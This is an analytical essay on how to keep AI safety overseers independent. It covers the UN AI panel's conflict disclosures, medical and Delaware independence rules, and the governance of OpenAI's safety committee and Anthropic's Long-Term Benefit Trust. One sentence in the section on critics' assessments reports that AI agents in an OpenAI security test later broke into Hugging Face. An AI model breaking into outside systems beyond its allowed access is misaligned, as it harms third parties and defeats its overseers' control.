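The United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. An early draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but included "potential and perceived" ones. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest at nomination, and members to do so throughout their terms, but it drops the phrase "potential and perceived". No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

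The resolution does not require the UN to publish members' disclosures, and it does not say what should happen when a member discloses a conflict. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the panel's rules of procedure open. The UN says on its website that the disclosures and members' service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial and independent.

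In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but published no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. They also noted that the emphasis on catastrophic risk in the panel's report matched the research of some of the panel's best-known members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its priorities.

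In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after a Byline Times investigation found that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. An acknowledged conflict does not show that anyone broke the rules, because the resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but not to avoid them. It also does not show that a donor changed the panel's findings. But without published declarations, outsiders cannot judge how serious the conflicts are.

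If the limit of two members per affiliation counts only employers, ten members from ten institutes could all comply with it while depending on the same donor.

Ties other than philanthropic funding also raised suspicion. When the General Assembly voted on the members, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee because of reported links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations. A separate UN-backed commission on AI includes the chief executives of Salesforce and Amazon, Common Dreams reported. Its members may share a belief in rapid deployment that is as strong as effective altruists' fear of it.

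### Whether a belief is a conflict of interest

Medicine has long had a version of this dispute, because panels that write treatment guidelines need experts, and experts have opinions. NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, has treated some opinions as interests that members must declare. The definition in *Managing Conflicts of Interest* includes a clear conclusion from a person's own research on the treatment under review, a public statement that could reasonably seem prejudicial, and a post held in an advocacy group with a direct interest. Under a similar rule for AI safety committees, a scientist would have to declare having published a paper that called a developer's virus tests too weak.

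In its 2012 guidelines on blood clots, the American College of Chest Physicians gave intellectual conflicts of interest as much weight as financial ones. It tried to keep experts from deciding recommendations if their own studies bore directly on them.

People who favor such rules argue that beliefs can influence people more than money does. *Beyond Money* (2020) points out that a doctor who refuses to provide a treatment on moral grounds may be protecting both their integrity and their standing among people who agree with them. A committee member who is prominent in a movement could feel the same pressure. *Understanding “interests”* (2025) cites growing evidence that non-financial interests cause problems, although researchers have studied them less than financial ones.

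Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, disagree. They argue that people can, at least in theory, get rid of a conflict of interest, for instance by selling shares, but not their training or convictions. They also argue that a conflict biases people in a consistent direction and can spread well beyond one person, as when tobacco companies paid for a whole body of research. They accept that personal relationships can create conflicts, since people predictably help their friends.

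Bero and Grundy also warn that rules on beliefs may exclude people unevenly. They cite an analysis of FDA advisory committees in which every recusal for an "intellectual conflict" preceded a decision that favored industry. The FDA had excluded nobody for supporting a product. The analysis can't show that the excluded experts would have changed the decisions, but officials seem to have noticed strong opinions only among critics. A developer might similarly consider a researcher biased for fearing AI but well informed for being enthusiastic about it.

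Their argument only partly applies to a safety committee. A guideline panel may choose among many treatments, but the committee mostly chooses between releasing and delaying one company's model. Anyone can predict the vote of a member who has pledged to oppose every new frontier model or never to slow a launch. A statute could address such pledges without treating general opinions about AI as conflicts of interest.

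### Friends and universities in Delaware's courts

Delaware's judges have often had to decide whether a friendship or a shared institution compromises a director's independence. *In re Oracle* (2003) began when shareholders accused Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, and three other directors of trading on inside information. Oracle asked two newer directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate, and they concluded that the company should not pursue the claims.

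One of the accused, Michael Boskin, was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the investigators. Another, a Stanford alumnus, had given the university large sums. Ellison had given it millions and discussed giving more. The investigators had tenure, and their jobs did not depend on these gifts. But Vice Chancellor Leo Strine ruled that they had failed to prove their independence, because people also care about friendship, gratitude and their standing in a community.

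The accused directors later won the case on its merits, so the professors may well have been right, even though they had not shown they were independent.

The result depended partly on who had the burden of proof. Special investigating committees must prove their own independence, while a shareholder who sues without first asking the board to act must usually show that directors lack it. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the shareholder failed to show this. The Delaware Supreme Court held that being Martha Stewart's friend and moving in her social circles were not enough to make directors unable to judge a claim against her. The friendship had to be so close that a director would rather risk their reputation than the relationship.

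The Supreme Court found such a relationship in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and a shareholder sued the company's managers and directors. One director, W.J. Rankin, had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to chief financial officer over 28 years. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 for a college building named after him. A lower court had considered Rankin independent because he once voted against the chief executive on a governance question, but the Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that voting against someone is easier than deciding to sue them.

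That distinction limits how far the Delaware cases apply to a safety committee, since a six-week delay is much less personal than a lawsuit. Still, Hwang and Kim found that boards were easier on chief executives with whom they had social ties, which suggests that friendship can matter in ordinary decisions too. At listed companies, Delaware's 2025 presumption makes such ties harder to use against directors who meet the exchange criteria. Blue Bell was not listed, so the presumption would not have covered Rankin.

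A safety statute could adopt Strine's approach by requiring the developer to prove that a member's friendships and institutional ties would not affect their judgment. A regulator could then ask about a shared laboratory, a mentor or a donated building without the legislature having to define friendship.

### Testing a cap on funding

A statute could disqualify anyone who depends on one outside funder for more than, for example, 25% of their income. But few researchers are paid directly by a foundation, so the cap must also cover the income of either the member's employer or the member's own team, and the choice between them greatly affects who is disqualified.

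| Candidate | Foundation's share of employer's income | Foundation's share of team's income | Cap on employer | Cap on team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor at a large university | 1% | 70% | Passes | Fails |
| Researcher at a small AI safety nonprofit | 60% | 60% | Fails | Fails |
| Analyst at a large think tank | 10% | 90% | Passes | Fails |
| Self-employed model tester | 15% | 15% | Passes | Passes |

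The cap on teams measures dependence better, since the professor's students could lose their jobs if the foundation withdrew. But that cap would exclude many of the people who study AI safety outside the AI developers. The cap on employers would exclude fewer people, but it favors large institutions for no good reason.

A compromise is to apply the team cap to the whole committee. At most one of five members could come from a team that gets over 25% of its income from any given funder. The funder would also have to commit its grant for the member's full term, so it could not withdraw the money after an unwelcome vote. The member could still hope for a renewal, but could not change the result alone unless the others were evenly split.

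The statute should treat a funder with a financial stake in a developer as an investor. Moskovitz, for example, put money into Anthropic in 2021. The same should apply to a foundation whose main donor holds the shares, even if the foundation holds none. Government grants need a separate rule, because a cap would exclude everyone at a national laboratory. Competitive grants from a public agency seem safe enough to exempt, but contracts that one official can cancel do not.

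### Disclosure and a mix of backgrounds

Unlike a cap, disclosure excludes nobody. Tucker and colleagues contrast the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of declarations of interest, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. For the UN panel, they favor published, itemized declarations and a committee with rules on recusal. Following their own advice, they disclosed that Dignum had belonged to the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

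Declarations should cover the people who prepare the committee's papers as well as its members. The IPCC's policy (2024) covers authors, review editors and the professional staff of its technical support units. Someone should also consider each person's roles together. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes how Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, has chaired a report for the British government, joined the advisory board of a research funding program and led a project funded by that program. Kahl worries that each role may be properly governed without anyone checking how they fit together.

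American law limits what a state can ask about people's associations. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organization they had joined or regularly supported in the past five years. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's demand that charities report their major donors to the state, because the state had not tailored the demand narrowly to its purpose. A safety statute should therefore require disclosure of paid work, grants, board seats and leading roles in groups that fund, advise or campaign about AI developers, but not of ordinary membership, small donations or attendance at meetings.

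Choosing members from a mix of backgrounds can address shared outlooks without judging any one person's outlook. Bero and Grundy suggest choosing panel members with contrasting opinions, appointing a chair with no financial conflict, and keeping members with such conflicts to fewer than half of the panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing each UN working group up to three experts with industry ties. Three would be a majority on a committee of five, so a statute would need a lower limit.

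Legislators could reserve seats for a specialist in dangerous-capability testing, a biosecurity or computer security expert, someone who has run safety in another industry, and a public representative. This would make it harder for one movement or group of founders to fill the committee. But members may then act as delegates for their profession.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view they represent. Courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce this requirement, because enforcing it would mean deciding which views count. A balance of professions and funding sources is easier to check.

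### Why a statute should not test beliefs

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so a developer may choose members for their opinions. The OpenAI Foundation presented Christiano's concern about catastrophic risk as a strength when it appointed him. A legislature that excluded people for having or lacking that concern would face serious constitutional objections.

In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of certain communist organizations to work in defense plants. The Court accepted that Congress could protect such plants from sabotage, but held that the law violated freedom of association because it covered passive members, people who disagreed with the organization's unlawful aims, and people in jobs that were not sensitive. A ban on effective altruists, or on members of a pro-acceleration group,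 from safety committees would be too broad in the same way.

*United States v. Brown* (1965) is an even closer parallel to rules on committee seats. Congress had barred Communist Party members from serving on union executive boards. The Court called the ban a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people or groups without a trial. It contrasted the ban with a banking law that kept people who worked for securities underwriters off bank boards, which was acceptable because holding both positions would tempt anyone, whatever their politics. A cap on funding resembles the banking law because it applies equally to grantees of a cautious foundation and those of an enthusiastic investor.

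The government has more freedom when it fills its own policy posts. *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) and *Branti v. Finkel* (1980) generally forbid officials to dismiss public employees for their party affiliation, except where the job requires a particular affiliation. The exception exists so that elected officials can have loyal people carry out their policies. A state might argue that it covers a safety committee whose members the state appoints, but those members should be free of loyalty to the government of the day.

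A belief test would also be easy to abuse. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, criticizes METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, partly because METR's chief executive has supported open borders. That opinion has nothing to do with whether METR tests models correctly. If the law allowed members to be excluded for their opinions, someone could use any member's old posts to remove them.

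A statute can bar members from voting on a case they have already decided. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court overturned a ruling against a training school because the agency's chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case. But in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped candidates for judge from announcing their views on disputed issues. The Court distinguished bias for or against a party from having a view about the law, which every competent judge has. A member who has written that AI could end humanity, or that regulation costs lives, could therefore serve, but a member who announced, before seeing the test results, that this developer's next model must or must not be released would have to sit out that vote.

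## Who appoints the members: the committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

If a statute restricts members' finances, jobs and grants but not their opinions, whoever appoints them can still choose them by opinion. Suppose 40 candidates qualify. Ten would approve almost any release, ten would delay almost any, and twenty would decide based on the test results. A committee of five chosen by lottery would have a majority of approvers about 9% of the time. A chief executive who had read the candidates' papers and interviews could appoint such a majority every time without anyone paying or promising the members anything, and each member might vote sincerely.

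### Possible appointers

Management knows the field and could fill a seat within a week, but it would be choosing the people who can say no to it. Guo and Masulis's work on nominating committees suggests boards are tougher when managers have no part in choosing directors.

The full board owes the company legal duties and can exclude managers from the vote. But the remaining directors approved the budget and sales targets that a six-week delay would disrupt.

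Shareholders could elect the members directly, which would stop management from replacing them at will. However, shareholders lose money from a delay, and if one shareholder has most of the votes, that shareholder chooses the members.

Sitting members can choose their own successors, as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do. This makes it hard for outsiders to fill the committee with their allies. But someone else has to choose the first members, and if most of them trust the developer too readily, their successors probably will too.

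An outside nominating body, such as a national academy of sciences, could offer three names for each seat and require the developer to pick one. The developer would keep some choice but could not choose someone not on the list. The nominators would also need to meet independence tests, since an academy may hope for donations from the developer.

A public authority, such as a regulator or an attorney general, has no share in the profits. But the government can have its own reasons to want a model released or delayed, and a new administration could replace the members with its own people.

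A statute could split the seats on a five-member committee so that no appointer fills three of them. The board might fill two from an outside shortlist and a regulator another two, and those four members could choose the fifth. This would be slower, and the four might disagree, so the statute would need a deadline and a fallback.

### How OpenAI's committee began

OpenAI (2024) formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The chief executive, Sam Altman, served on it with three other directors, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Altman was still a member when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

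Altman left the committee later in 2024, and Kolter now chairs it. On September 15, 2024, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit passed a resolution setting out the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published the resolution.

### The attorneys general's terms

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. They agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes Delaware's, which are nearly the same.

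The committee belongs to the foundation, not to the company that builds and sells the models. It can review OpenAI's safety and security practices and require changes, including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee this approval right, and OpenAI must send the contract and any material amendments to the California attorney general.

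On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who balance the two.

The committee's chair must be a director of the foundation and may not be a director of the company. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus any other information they receive about safety. These rights would not help if testers reported the 4 dangerous answers to a manager who never told the board. The foundation could then use a separate clause entitling it to reasonable free access to the company's models, research and employees. The foundation's board decides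 any disagreement between the two sides about what is reasonable.

Within a year, at least one more foundation director had to serve only on the foundation's board. The memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean one already in office when OpenAI signed it. OpenAI's *Our structure* also described a second director who would "transition" to serving only on the foundation's board. OpenAI instead met the requirement in September 2026 by appointing a newcomer, Paul Christiano, its former head of alignment research. A newcomer may be the better choice because he has never voted on the company's business plans.

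### What the terms leave out

Neither set of terms specifies who appoints the committee's members. A Delaware corporation's board normally appoints its own committees, so the foundation's board presumably chooses the members. The foundation has no shareholders, so its board presumably also fills its own vacancies.

The memorandum describes independent directors only for the board of the company, a public benefit corporation (PBC). Most of that board's directors must be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers and, "in the determination of the PBC Board", must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The Delaware terms also leave that determination to the company's board.

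This is a catch-all standard with only one bright-line test, fewer than the stock exchange rules have. It has no look-back period, so a manager could qualify the day after resigning if the board saw no problem. It sets no limit on fees, on shareholdings or on business between OpenAI and a director's own company.

None of this applies to the safety committee as such. The terms bar its chair from being a director of the company but do not otherwise require its members to be independent of anyone.

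### Who serves, and on which boards

The committee had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and all except Kolter were also company directors. Inside Philanthropy named Kolter, D'Angelo and Nakasone as members in August 2026, and Christiano joined the next month. It is unclear whether Seligman still serves.

Kolter and Christiano sit only on the foundation's board, while D'Angelo and Nakasone sit on both boards. If these four are the whole committee, the two directors with a duty to the company's shareholders can tie with the others but can't outvote them. If Seligman is still a member, the directors with that duty have a three-to-two majority.

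D'Angelo's case shows how little a single test can reveal about independence. He is the only director who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and still has a seat, so he has opposed the chief executive at some risk to himself. But he runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit show that D'Angelo also held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The exchange tests would cover Quora's payments to OpenAI but not the Cerebras shares, which a ban on holding suppliers' shares would include.

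Nine of the foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, Vince runs the bank BNY, and both banks buy OpenAI's services. Vince was also once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, according to the OpenAI Foundation. That experience is useful for a director overseeing a dangerous business.

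OpenAI said the boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success together. Two boards with different members might give managers conflicting instructions, and a foundation director who never attended the company's meetings might learn of a problem too late. But observers, a role Kolter and Christiano already fill, could solve much of the information problem.

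Because of the overlap, nine people must supervise themselves. They may approve a launch plan as company directors and then, as foundation directors, decide who sits on the committee that can stop it. The attorneys general require them to take yearly training on their separate duties, which may help them notice a conflict but does not remove it.

### The critics' assessments and OpenAI's account

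Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, has assessed it twice, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology signed both assessments. The coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have given the nonprofit no control over safety. But it warned that if the directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors would be "effectively meaningless".

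The coalition also objected that the company's board judges its own members' independence, and feared the board would interpret the standard too narrowly. OpenAI then considered every foundation director except Altman independent, including some whose businesses dealt with the company.

Another objection concerned the foundation's financial interest in the company. It held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that would give it more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition argued that the warrant could make the foundation favor speed and bias the committee's decisions. The coalition later estimated that the stake was worth about $190 billion after a funding round in March 2026. If a six-week delay reduced the company's value by 2%, the foundation's stake would fall by $3.8 billion.

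OpenAI presents the stake as an advantage because it gives the foundation more to spend on charity as the company grows. Committee members can't keep any of the money, but a director who hopes to fund medical research with it may still find a delay painful. The rule against considering stockholders' financial interests presumably covers the foundation's own interest, though a violation would be hard to prove.

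In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance point by point. It counted six of the foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and rated the promise of a mostly independent company board "potentially noncompliant". It acknowledged that OpenAI met the requirement under a narrow definition, because Altman was the only manager on the board. The coalition asked OpenAI to publish which directors it considers independent and by what standard.

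The same assessment reports the best public evidence that the committee can resist the company. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He added that its requests for more data had delayed other releases and that nobody had pushed back. This is the chair's own account, and the public doesn't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. But he gave it under oath, and it suggests that overlapping boards have not made the committee powerless.

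The coalition was more worried about the committee's ability to find problems. It found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, had any staff of its own. In June 2026, OpenAI employees linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's security tests but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents later broke into Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

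Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a grantmaking organization. The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI undervalues the foundation's power over safety. The question was about research staff, so Taylor may only have meant that the safety researchers work for the company.

In 2025, the coalition asked for a new foundation director with relevant expertise, and Christiano qualifies. But the *OpenAI Report Card* credited OpenAI only with meeting the minimum requirement, because the other nine directors still sit on both boards.

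### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's safety and risk committee is part of the company's own board, so the choice of directors limits who can serve on it. In October 2026, just before the company went public, six of the seven seats were filled, according to loops:

| Directors | Who elected them |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders |
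| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| One vacant seat | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. With one of the trust's seats vacant, they made up only half the board. The company's charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie on the board, so he could apparently have decided who sat on the safety and risk committee if the directors had split three to three. This power may have been meant only to prevent deadlock, and Anthropic expected to amend the charter for the listing. But the trust still has to fill its seats promptly to keep its majority.

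Since the listing, the founders have had enough votes to choose the directors whom the trust doesn't elect. A safety committee of Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan would include no managers, while one of the two Amodeis and Narasimhan would have a majority of managers. No Nasdaq rule or statute would prevent either choice.

Even directors whom the trust elects could have business ties to Anthropic. For example, Narasimhan has led the drug company Novartis, so an independence test would have to account for how much Novartis buys from Anthropic. A director elected by the trust does not owe the seat to management but could still have other reasons to please management.

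Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. Anthropic's prospectus describes only the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. A member of its safety and risk committee may therefore consider what a six-week delay would cost shareholders, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do.

### Who could change the majority within a year

If a committee starts to delay releases, the developer's leaders or investors may try to replace its members. The table shows who could give each committee a new majority within a year.

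| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | No: one vote of eleven on the foundation's board | No, except perhaps by breaking a tie under the charter before the listing |
| Directors | Yes: any six of the foundation's eleven | Yes: a majority of the company's board |
| Body above the company | The foundation, through its board | The trust, by replacing the directors it elects |
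| Founders | No special power | Not alone, but possibly together with employees |
| Outside investors | No direct power | No direct power over the trust's directors |

At OpenAI, the nine directors who sit on both boards could presumably replace most of the committee at a single meeting. They would have to keep a chair who is not a director of the company, but could outvote that chair. The California memorandum requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority but does not mention changes of members. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to notice of significant governance changes, which might include replacing most of the committee's members. Either attorney general could sue if the directors acted against the mission, but by then the new members might have approved the model.

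OpenAI's investors have less formal power over the committee. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the foundation opposed a removal with 26% of the votes, the other shareholders would need about nine tenths of the remaining votes. A removed director could still stay on the foundation's board and its committee. But investors and employees can force directors out without formal power, as they did in November 2023.

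At Anthropic, the trust could replace its directors, and the new board majority could then change the committee. This takes one more step than at OpenAI, and the trustees, who take the first step, do not run the company or own shares in it. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees might support doing so if a delay threatened the value of their shares.

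Anthropic separates the appointers from the business more clearly, while OpenAI gives its committee a stricter duty and an explicit power to stop a release. A statute could combine the two by giving members a duty to safety alone and having people with no role in the company appoint them. It could also require 60 days' public notice before any member is replaced, and let the old committee finish any review it had begun.

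### The nominating committee in the Facebook order

In 2019 the FTC tried to solve a similar problem at Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, held most of the shareholder votes and could therefore choose the directors. The FTC had accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and set up an independent privacy committee on its board.

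Under the FTC's order, a nominating committee of independent directors chooses the privacy committee's members, and removing a member requires a supermajority. The privacy committee approves the officers who run the privacy program, and only that committee can remove them.

This arrangement kept Zuckerberg from picking the privacy committee's members himself, but the nominators were Facebook directors, and his votes could elect them. Two of the five FTC commissioners opposed the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not meaningfully change the company's structure or financial incentives.

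The design would work better at Anthropic, where the trust elects directors whom the founders' votes can't replace. Those directors could nominate the members of the safety and risk committee. At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano could nominate the members, since neither is a director of the company. But the nine directors who sit on both boards could outvote them when the foundation next chose its directors, so a statute would need to let someone outside OpenAI fill the nominators' seats.

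## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: independence of the trustees

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect members of the company's board, so those directors can be independent of management only if the trustees are. No law required Anthropic to create the trust or specified whom to choose as trustees. The company and its outside lawyers wrote the rules, which makes the trust one of the few working examples of a developer setting independence tests for its own overseers.

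### A stockholder with nothing to gain

Anthropic argued in its 2023 announcement of the trust that corporate law pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, partly because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Directors of a public benefit corporation may also weigh other people's interests, but the pressure remains because those people have no vote. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a stockholder with no financial stake. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, which elects some of the directors.

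Morley, Berger and Simmerman drafted the trust's design as Anthropic's outside counsel and explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts serve named beneficiaries, but this one is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Its trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic combine profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Class T stock had a very small claim on profits in 2023 but has none under the October 2026 registration statement.

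The trust's Class T stock at first elected one of five directors, and was to elect two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the board has since grown to seven and that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. Some press reports in October still said the trust would get a majority eventually.

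Four directors chosen by the trust, a majority of the board, served together only from mid-April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined, until Jay Kreps resigned in May. loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest, and notes that the trust had not filled his seat by early October. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders or the board, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

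### How far the trustees' power reaches

Just before the registration statement appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) carried a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article that described the trust as able to block important decisions. The registration statement suggests that the trust has less power than that. Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can give advice and replace directors.

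Suppose the trustees hear that a new model gave 4 dangerous answers in 200 and that the board still plans to launch on Monday. They can ask for the test results, because an agreement with the company entitles them to any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. If the trustees then want a delay, they can tell the board. If the board ignores them, they can remove some of the directors and elect others who can vote for a delay, but all of this would have to happen by Monday.

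The trustees might also not hear about a release in time. Anthropic must notify them before certain major steps, but the examples loops gives are handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares, neither of which is an ordinary release. The trust therefore affects a release mainly through the people it has already put on the board. In October, both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were directors the trust had elected.

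In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it expected the trust to deal with long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than just reach the market first. Anthropic never meant the trust to intervene in everyday business.

### What a trustee may not have

When Ben Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic set out its criteria for trustees: they are independent of management and investors, own no equity in the company, receive no share of its profits, and are paid only for their work. The ban on equity is stricter than the stock exchanges' independence rules and closer to the rule for auditors.

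The auditors' rule also covers spouses, dependents and some indirect stakes, none of which Anthropic's announcements mention. The omission of indirect stakes could matter because Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, so a trustee with a large holding in either company would have an indirect stake in Anthropic. A trustee who owned shares in a rival would also satisfy the published wording.

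The announcements give no look-back period for past employment, no cooling-off period before a trustee may join the company, no limit on outside funding, and no figure for trustees' pay. Anthropic may have private rules on all of these, but outsiders cannot use them to check a trustee's independence. The most visible result was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the trust to an executive post at Anthropic in August 2026.

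Anthropic's plan to give money away creates a newer problem for the trustees' independence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on November 20. The fund is separate from the trust and will donate to philanthropic organizations, among other things. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a large health charity, and the other trustees have ties to a think tank, a research institute and a university. If the fund supported any of these, a trustee with no equity would still have a reason to care about the share price, since a 2% fall would cost the fund $1.5 billion. A rule barring grants to trustees' employers would be an easy way to remove this incentive.

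Trustees can also become involved in the work they oversee. Anthropic said that Bernanke would lend his insight to its economic research and other areas of its work. His expertise is valuable there, and the risk is small while he comments on labor markets. But a trustee who helped design a dangerous-capability test would later have to judge directors who had relied on it. Unlike the auditor rules, the published criteria for trustees don't mention checking one's own work.

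### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year of searching and interviewing for people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Morley and colleagues write that "the company" chose them, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders were involved. These accounts are compatible because founders sat on the board.

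Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves. Under the final prospectus, they do so by majority vote and give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice. The lawyers had earlier described a stronger duty, under which trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive and consider their views. Anthropic still used the word "consultation" when Bernanke joined in 2026. The notice requirement may have replaced that duty or been added to it.

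The company has no veto in any of these accounts. But Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that receives the notice, so management learns of a candidate before the appointment is final. Trustees who need the company's cooperation all year may prefer a candidate its leaders like. Still, a right to comment gives the company much less influence than a seat on the selection panel would.

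Trustees serve one-year terms, which their colleagues can renew without limit. The lawyers wanted peers to re-evaluate trustees frequently. Because colleagues decide on renewals, two or three of them can end a trustee's service by declining to renew it, but management can't. Shah, who has chaired the trust since 2023, has presumably had a vote on every later appointment.

### Five seats, rarely full

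The table follows the membership from the announcements and from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic names Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, joins | 4 |
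| January 2026 | Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson have finished their terms | 3 |
| July 2026 | Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves for Anthropic | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins | 4 |

Lichtenberg dates Bernanke's arrival to June, but that does not change the count. According to these dates, the trust has not had all five trustees since 2023. When only three are serving, two could form a majority and decide who holds four of the seven board seats at a $1.5 trillion company. Vacancies also make each remaining trustee's conflicts of interest more important.

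Three of the five trustees who left did so in connection with another job. Matheny wanted to avoid conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, Christiano went to the federal institute that tests AI models, and Cuéllar joined Anthropic. The first two departures suggest that people took conflicts of interest seriously, whether or not a rule required it. A trustee who shaped government policy on AI, or tested Anthropic's models for the government, would have had competing obligations. Cuéllar's conflict would have come from his position at Anthropic.

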